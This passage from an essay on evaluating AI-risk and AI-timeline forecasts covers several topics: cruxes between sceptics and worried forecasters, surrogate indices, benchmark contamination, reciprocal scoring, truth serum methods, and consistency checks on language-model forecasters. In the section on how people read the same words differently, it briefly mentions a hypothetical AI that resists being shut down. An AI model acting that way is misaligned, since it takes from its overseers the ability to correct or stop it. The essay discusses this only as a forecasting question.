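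| | Chance of the finding | Risk now | Risk if found | Risk if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| Worried participant | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

The researchers combined the pair's probabilities for the finding into a single figure of about 22%.

Expected gap = 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

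The expected gap shrinks by about one point, or roughly 5%. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 1.22 points, slightly more than their rounded figures imply.) If METR did find these abilities, this pair would disagree more than before. The expected narrowing comes entirely from the case in which METR doesn't find them and the worried participant becomes slightly less worried.

Even a good indicator can leave most of a disagreement in place, so 5% is not as small as it sounds. Suppose a second forecaster gives the 2040 claim an 80% chance and agrees about the 60% and the 20%. They would move to 92% if the indicator appeared and 67% if it didn't. By the same method, the expected gap between the two forecasters falls from 50 points to about 44, a reduction of 13%.

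Several near-term questions together might explain more than any one of them, but the researchers didn't ask for forecasts on combinations. If ten questions each closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close about 40% of the original gap. That looks optimistic, because the next best question, about robotics, closed less than 3% for the median pair, and the answers to many of the questions would probably overlap.

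Much of the disagreement was about later events. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When the researchers asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%. Results from 2030 can do little to settle whether something takes 20 years or 400.

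### Why the same event means different things

The sceptics' low initial estimates also limited how far any question could change those estimates. A forecaster at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, give more than a 10% chance to a finding that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

People may also disagree about whether an event should raise or lower their forecasts. In McCaslin's study, learning that no capable and aligned AI existed by 2070 would raise the experts' estimates of extinction risk by about half on average and lower the superforecasters' by about a fifth. The superforecasters may have imagined a world without very capable AI, while the experts may have imagined one with capable AI that nobody could control.

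In the adversarial collaboration, faster US economic growth gave the median participant in both groups no information about the risk. Some participants thought growth could be a worrying sign that AI was more capable, but also a reassuring sign that people had made it safe enough to use. A question about China and Taiwan removed almost none of the median participant's uncertainty in either group. Hickman suggests asking how Chinese control of chip manufacturing in Taiwan would change a person's estimate, which may still be useful for some people.

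*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* also suggests that people imagine different events when they read the same words. When asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a minor incident that technically meets the rules. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* criticises comparing people through a shared list of questions more broadly, because those who disagree often see the world differently to begin with. The list may therefore leave out the event that one of them considers most important.

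Among the questions due by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming more worried, and the worried group from leading alignment researchers becoming less worried. Both choices are reasonable, because experts usually change their minds for a reason, but a change of mind alone wouldn't reveal that reason. The two questions also wouldn't bring the groups together. The one about alignment researchers would widen the gap for the median pair, because the sceptic in that pair wouldn't respond to it.

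### The surrogate index

Susan Athey and other economists developed a more formal way to combine early signs, called the *surrogate index*. It estimates the long-term effect of a treatment, such as a job-training programme, from several short-term results. Researchers first use older data that include the long-term outcome to learn how the short-term results predict it. They then measure the new treatment's effect on the short-term results and use the relationship found in the older data to estimate its long-term effect.

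Suppose a trial gives AI agents to some companies but not others, and we want to know how the agents will affect the number of remote staff ten years later. In data on earlier office software, each 10-point rise in the share of tasks done by software went with 4% fewer staff after ten years. Each 10% cut in first-year hiring went with another 5% fewer. In the trial, the agents raise the share of tasks done by software by 20 points and cut hiring by 6%.

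Predicted fall in staff = 2 × 4% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%

The key assumption is that the short-term results capture everything about the treatment that matters for the long-term outcome. Once we know a company's task share and hiring, also knowing whether it received the agents should not improve our prediction of its future staffing. This would be false if the agents also let customers do for themselves what they used to pay the company to do. Staffing could then fall by far more than 11%, with no sign of it in the first year's hiring. The relationship found with earlier software also has to hold for AI agents, which may replace staff in different ways.

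The surrogate index estimates how much a treatment changes an outcome, while the 2028 indicator changes the probability of a claim. But both work only if the link between early and late events holds.

### When the benchmark rises alone

A benchmark can stop being a good proxy once developers have a reason to raise its score directly. Suppose the researchers add a benchmark of office tasks to their index, and in the older data, 10 extra points on it went with 3% fewer staff. Developers then train their agents on tasks very similar to the benchmark's, and scores rise by 30 points while the agents get no better at the companies' own work. The index now predicts a further 9% fall in staff that won't happen.

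This is a realistic worry. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to show further progress. They also describe widespread evidence that test questions have ended up in training data. The gap Naam found between METR's test results and daily work at OpenAI may be a milder example of the same problem.

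The same failure would weaken the 2028 indicator. Suppose an AI system that would otherwise fail the test has a 40% chance of passing because it was trained on similar projects.

Chance of passing if the claim is true = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76

Chance of passing if the claim is false = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52

Forecast after a pass = (0.3 × 0.76) ÷ (0.3 × 0.76 + 0.7 × 0.52) ≈ 39%

A pass now raises the forecast to 39% instead of 56%. A failure still lowers it to 18%, because a system that fails despite the extra training would also have failed without it, but the chance of a failure drops from 68% to 41%. So when people can train for a test, failing it is stronger evidence than passing it.

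Allowing for this in 2026 is good practice, but making the same adjustment in 2028, after a pass the forecaster didn't want, looks much like the sceptic's excuse. The forecaster could avoid the argument by specifying that only projects kept secret from developers count. Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of protected test, along with benchmarks that get new questions every month. The forecaster could also require a sign closer to the effect itself, such as companies paying AI systems for whole projects they used to give to freelancers. That would be harder to fake, but it would probably also appear later, making it less useful as an early indicator.

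### Links that nobody has tested

The 60% and the 20% in the worked case are themselves forecasts, and the result depends heavily on them. If the indicator actually has a 10% chance of appearing when the claim is false, rather than 20%, the forecast should rise to 72%. If that chance is 40%, the forecast should rise only to 39%.

By 2040 we will have only one outcome to check these numbers against. If AI does most remote work, the indicator's appearance or absence will be weak evidence about the 60% and no evidence about the 20%. Forecasters could look at how often similar milestones preceded widespread use of earlier technologies, but they would have to decide which technologies are similar to AI.

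McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether people make accurate conditional forecasts. Their participants often began with contradictory answers, for example by implying that an indicator and extinction were more likely to happen together than extinction was to happen at all. The researchers suggest surveying participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their estimates as they said they would. This would be a useful test of consistency, but participants could pass it even if the changes they had planned were wrong.

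### Change without warning

The 2040 claim might come true in ways that produce no early sign. Suppose half of the forecaster's 30% comes from gradual progress, which would certainly produce the indicator by 2028. The other half comes from a sudden breakthrough in the 2030s, which would leave the indicator with the same 20% chance it has if the claim is false. The average over the two routes is still 60%, so every earlier result stays the same.

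If 2028 ends without the indicator, gradual progress is ruled out, and only the sudden route remains.

Chance of a sudden breakthrough = (0.15 × 0.8) ÷ 0.68 ≈ 18%

The overall forecast has fallen from 30% to 18%, but the chance of a sudden change has risen from 15% to 18%. A government that relaxed because the indicator never appeared would be less prepared for a sudden change, the only kind still possible.

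Sarma and colleagues want monitoring that can detect abrupt changes as well as project existing trends. They think the most relevant early sign is how much AI is speeding up AI research, which the leading laboratories are best placed to measure. Competition and fear of regulation may make the laboratories reluctant to share those figures. More frequent monitoring would help if a breakthrough took months to spread through the economy, but it can't detect a breakthrough before it happens.

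## Can a forecast be judged before any outcome is known?

Some tests of a forecast need no outcome, which is useful because even a good early sign can take years to appear. We can compare a forecast with what other skilled people say, check whether one person's probabilities are consistent with each other, and watch how a probability changes as news arrives. We can use these tests today on forecasts about 2100. A forecast can pass them all and still be badly wrong, so they are better at finding faults than at showing that a forecast is good.

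### Predicting what others will say

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another skilled group's answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions that nobody can resolve soon, or ever, such as how many deaths a policy would prevent. The organiser recruits people with good track records and splits them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person then predicts the other group's median forecast, and the prize shrinks as the squared distance between the prediction and that median grows.

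Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers can do as well by agreeing on a lazy answer as by working carefully, even though the hope is that the best way to predict what careful people will say is to be careful yourself. Suppose three people must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, the other two can win only by doing it too.

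This argument assumes that careful people all reach the same answer. That is doubtful for extinction from AI, since months of discussion in the 2022 tournament changed few minds.

Forecasters also have a reason to ignore anything that only they know. Karger and colleagues suggest countering this with large groups. If each member of the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the same obscure article, a group of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). A group of 12, about the size they used in one of their studies, would miss it 28% of the time.

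### Two experiments

In June 2021 the researchers asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned these participants to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another competed to come closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the third received prizes by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

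| Group | Error of best guess | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People scored against superforecasters did about as well on best guesses as people scored against outcomes, and clearly better than the lottery group. They did slightly worse on the second measure (p = 0.03), but that result is hard to interpret because the measure isn't a proper scoring rule for percentiles. It adds up the squared distances between the outcome and five percentiles each person stated, from the 5th to the 95th, so someone who gave their best guess five times would expect to beat someone who honestly stated a range.

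The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people, but its questions suited the method. Participants could look up current figures, and the outcomes were due within weeks. People forecasting the chance of extinction by 2100 have no current figure to start from.

The second study started with the kind of question the method was designed for, asking two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters in August 2020 how 13 policies or bundles of policies would affect US Covid deaths. The teams' rankings of the policies were similar, with a correlation of 0.83. In their pooled forecasts, the most effective option was a bundle of mask rules, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which was expected to prevent over 40,000 deaths in 2020. Later research supports parts of the ranking, such as the weak effect of banning only large gatherings, but several studies found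 weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders.

The teams also forecast total deaths without any new policy, which we can compare with what happened.

| Year | Pooled median forecast | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 280,000 | Just under 379,000 |
| 2021 | 110,000 | Just under 317,000 by 29 September |

The forecasts were much too low in both years. A ranking of policies could be right even if the totals are wrong, but agreement between two independent teams was not enough to show that their numbers were accurate.

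### Paying people to share a mistake

Reciprocal scoring rewards an error if everyone makes it. In Karger and colleagues' mathematical model, forecasters care about being right and also want the prize for matching others, so their best answer is a weighted average of what they believe and what they expect others to say.

Forecast = (a × own belief + b × expected forecast of others) ÷ (a + b)

Here a is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and b is the strength of the prize. Suppose that in August 2020 a forecaster correctly expected 380,000 deaths but thought others would say 280,000. The forecaster would say 330,000 if a and b were equal, and 305,000 if b were three times a.

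A larger prize makes people work harder, but it also gives anyone who disagrees with the majority a stronger incentive to shift their forecast towards the majority view. The model avoids this conflict by assuming that each person's own evidence is also their best guide to what others will say. In a survey after the Covid study, 12 of the 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

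In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters both gave low probabilities to the benchmark scores that AI later reached. Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers, so someone who foresaw those scores would have lost money by giving them a high probability.

### Who predicted the others best?

That tournament used reciprocal scoring because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that most of the prize money was for other things, such as persuading people, forecasting smaller disasters and guessing what other participants would say. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants best at predicting others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

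This could mean that better forecasters see less danger, but it could also arise because people often assume that others think as they do. Suppose the group's median estimate of the risk is 1%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and expects others to agree will predict the median exactly. Someone who puts it at 20% and guesses that others are at half that will predict 10%, missing by nine percentage points and scoring worse regardless of the true risk.

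Some evidence supports this explanation. In the tournament's 2025 journal paper, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most convinced of AI's dangers overestimated others' long-range forecasts of those dangers. If predicting others' forecasts well were a good sign of general accuracy, we might expect more accurate participants to give lower risk estimates. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between risk estimates and accuracy on questions that had resolved.

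Publishing the results creates another problem. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that future participants can start from the tournament's medians. If I expect you to say something close to the published 1%, I should say that too, even if neither of us has learned anything. Estimates could then converge over several tournaments, which would look like growing knowledge.

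Organisers could reduce this effect by asking new questions and keeping the medians private until everyone has answered, but this would not remove biases the forecasters already share. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues recommend predicting others' judgements as a supplement to scoring on outcomes, which is more defensible than using it as a replacement.

### Truth serum and markets without outcomes

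The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, gives people with unpopular views a better chance of scoring well. Respondents give their own answer and predict how many others will choose each answer. An answer earns a good score if it is more common than people predicted. For example, if 40% of a panel say that AI will do most remote work by 2040, but everyone had predicted that 25% would, that answer scores well even though only a minority gave it.

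Score for "yes" = ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 0.47

Score for "no" = ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) ≈ −0.22

Respondents receive a separate score for their predictions. The method encourages honesty because people can treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about what others think, so someone who believes "yes" will tend to expect more "yes" answers than the rest of the panel does. Karger and colleagues cite evidence that the method makes people more honest in online surveys, but the 40% could still be wrong even if they answered honestly.

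In a *self-resolving prediction market*, people forecast one after another and can see the earlier forecasts. The market stops at a random moment, and the organiser pays the earlier participants using the final forecast in place of the outcome. The last person has the most information, so the others have a reason to move towards what they think a well-informed person will say. But if they expect the last person to repeat a popular mistake, their best strategy is to make the same mistake.

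### Probabilities that don't fit together

Checking one person's forecasts against each other doesn't push them toward the crowd's view. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%. An event can't be less likely than a more specific version of it, and it can't be less likely to happen by 2040 than by 2035. The chance that two events both happen must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second if the first happens.

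Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving between 2027 and 2030, a 25% chance of arriving between 2031 and 2035, and a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. Each number might seem reasonable on its own, but together they are inconsistent, because the chances for the two shorter periods add up to 50%, not 40%.

If this person is willing to bet at their own odds, they will lose money whatever happens. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if AGI arrives in the period it covers. Another person sells them a ticket for each shorter period at 25 cents and buys a ticket for the whole period from them at 40 cents.

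| AGI arrives | Paid for two tickets | Received for one ticket | Winnings | Paid out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2030 | −50¢ | +40¢ | +$1 | −$1 | −10¢ |
| 2031 to 2035 | −50¢ | +40¢ | +$1 | −$1 | −10¢ |
| Later or never | −50¢ | +40¢ | 0 | 0 | −10¢ |

The sure loss proves that at least one number is wrong, but not which one. The forecaster could remove the loss by raising the 40% to 50% or by lowering each 25% to 20%. We also can't use consistency to decide which of two people to believe, because someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 6% can both be consistent.

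### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Language models are convenient for studying this question because researchers can ask them thousands of related questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten kinds of consistency check to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It measured inconsistency as the profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts, and compared this with the models' Brier scores on questions from forecasting platforms and questions generated from news articles, all of which resolved in mid-2024.

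The table gives some of the correlations. A positive number means that less consistent models also tended to be less accurate.

| Measure | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on the MMLU exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The "expected evidence" check applies the rule from the remote-work example, where the average of the two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each was, had to equal the original 30%.

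The conditional probability check did best, possibly because lazy answers fail it. A model that gives 50% for every question passes the negation and expected-evidence checks but fails this one, because it gives 50% for two events both happening when its other answers imply 50% of 50%, or 25%.

The bottom row is a useful baseline because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so we would expect some correlation even if consistency added no information. Across all ten checks, consistency was only slightly more informative than the models' scores on a general exam. The study also covered few models, all of them now old.

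Making a model's forecasts more consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to remove particular inconsistencies, the forecasts did better on the checks for those inconsistencies but didn't reliably become more accurate.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses an election example to show why making forecasts consistent doesn't always make each one more accurate. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, which can't both be right. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the correction makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right.

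Their solution is to use the model's reasons as well as its numbers. For each question, they generate related questions and ask GPT-5.1, with access to a search engine, to answer them all. A smaller model that they trained for the task then reads the forecasts and the reasoning and revises the numbers. If the first forecast rests on who will win the nomination and the second on opinion polls, the smaller model can take both into account.

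They tested this on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench. The table compares it with some alternatives.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of deadlines and thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Revise using the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average ten runs of the original model | −6.6% | −53% |
| Move to the nearest consistent numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask an untrained model to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |

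The two methods that removed every inconsistency did worse than averaging ten runs, and one made the forecasts less accurate than before. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their own method, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the extra information that reconciling forecasts brings together. Human forecasters, too, could treat an inconsistency as a reason to reread their arguments before changing any numbers. But all the questions resolved within months, so the study doesn't show that the same method would improve forecasts for 2050.

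### How much should a forecast move?

We can also use the expected-evidence rule to check how a forecast changes. Under this rule, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later.

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin show that this rule also limits how much a forecast should move. Let p be today's probability and q a later one. They measure movement by (q − p)² and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Because the average of q is p:

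Average of (q − p)² = average of q² − p² = p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q)

Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the remote-work example, the forecast started at 30%, with a 32% chance of rising to 56% and a 68% chance of falling to 18%.

Expected movement = 0.32 × 0.2625² + 0.68 × 0.1235² ≈ 0.032

Expected fall in uncertainty = 0.21 − 0.178 ≈ 0.032

The same equation holds at every step, so we can add the steps together. Uncertainty is zero once a question resolves, so total movement by then should average p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability.

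Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 20% to 50%, back to 20%, and then to 50% again.

Movement so far = 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.27

Starting uncertainty = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

The forecast has already moved more than it should, on average, by the time the question resolves. It is also back at 50%, where uncertainty is 0.25, so we should expect a further 0.25 of movement. This suggests that the forecaster is overreacting to news, or perhaps to their own mood.

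One path doesn't prove it, but we can work out how often a good forecaster could follow this path. If 20% is the right probability, it can rise to 50% at most 40% of the time, because the event must happen in half of those cases and happens only 20% of the time overall. A similar calculation gives at most 62.5% for falling from 50% to 20%.

Largest chance of the whole path = 0.4 × 0.625 × 0.4 = 10%

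So up to one good forecaster in ten could have such a record on a question like this. If we pick the most erratic of 50 forecasters, we should expect a similar record even if nobody is overreacting. A fair test would combine many forecasters and many questions with different causes.

Too little movement is also a fault. A forecast that climbs from 50% to 95% in 45 steps of one point has total movement of only 0.0045, while its uncertainty has fallen by about 0.20. Anyone watching would have learned to expect the next rise, so the forecaster should have raised the probability sooner. But if someone says 20% every month whatever the news, both the movement and the fall in uncertainty are zero, so the test can't detect the problem before the question resolves.

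### Why a median date can keep slipping

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2035, but not to the median date on which someone expects AGI. Suppose a forecaster always thinks there is a 7% chance that AGI will arrive in the next year, if it hasn't arrived already. The table shows their forecasts over time if it doesn't arrive.

| Start of | Chance of AGI by the end of 2035 | Median arrival date |
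|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 52% | Mid-2035 |
| 2027 | 48% | Mid-2036 |
| 2030 | 35% | Mid-2039 |
| 2035 | 7% | Mid-2044 |

The median moves a year later every year, as anyone could have predicted in 2026, even though the forecaster has done nothing wrong. The probability of AGI by 2035 also falls if AGI doesn't arrive, but the small chance that AGI arrives and the probability jumps to 100% balances the likely fall.

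Chance expected a year later = 0.07 × 100% + 0.93 × 48% ≈ 52%

This weakens the case against forecasters who have long placed human-level AI a couple of decades away. A forecaster who thinks the chance of a breakthrough is about the same each year could keep giving that answer without being inconsistent. A forecaster who ignores the evidence could also keep giving it, and we can't tell the two apart from the dates alone.

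### The recent shifts in AI timelines

Forecasters usually report changes in AI timelines as changes in a median, so we have to convert them to probabilities for a fixed date before using the test. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If we assume a constant chance of arrival over time and about three months between the forecasts, his probability of an automated coder by the end of 2029 rose from 50% to roughly 69%. This is only an illustration, because his real forecast almost certainly had a different shape.

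Movement = (0.69 − 0.50)² ≈ 0.04

Fall in uncertainty = 0.25 − 0.69 × 0.31 ≈ 0.04

The two numbers match, as they would after any single move from 50%, because (q − 0.5)² always equals 0.25 − q(1 − q). A median is the date by which an event has a 50% probability of happening, so one shift in a median can never fail this test.

A series of shifts is more informative. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a slower pace after grading their predictions for 2025, then moved their dates earlier during 2026. Suppose a forecaster with a similar pattern of revisions first gave a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, then changed this to 35%, then 50%, then 75%.

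Movement = 0.15² + 0.15² + 0.25² ≈ 0.11

Fall in uncertainty = 0.25 − 0.19 ≈ 0.06

The forecast has moved more than its uncertainty has fallen, but a good forecaster could follow this path up to 36% of the time, so critics who treat such a reversal as proof of bad judgement are wrong. METR's findings about the pace of work at Anthropic were also new information, and ignoring them would have made the forecasts steadier but probably worse.

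The project's three updates in 2026 all moved its forecast dates earlier. If moves in either direction were equally likely, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that the forecasters adjusted too slowly. The updates also emphasised different milestones, from automated coding to outperforming the best research teams, and a strict test would have to use the same milestone throughout.

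Changes in a group's forecasts are even harder to interpret, because its members react to many of the same AI systems. If a thousand people change their forecasts after the release of one model, they provide little more evidence about whether forecasters overreact than one person does. A survey's median can also move because different people answered it, even if nobody changed their mind.

Forecasters could make these checks much easier by publishing probabilities for fixed dates alongside their medians. If a group updated its probability of AGI by 2035 every quarter, using the same definition each time, readers would have 20 revisions to examine after five years. Adding probabilities for 2030 and 2040 would also let readers check whether the forecasts are consistent with each other.
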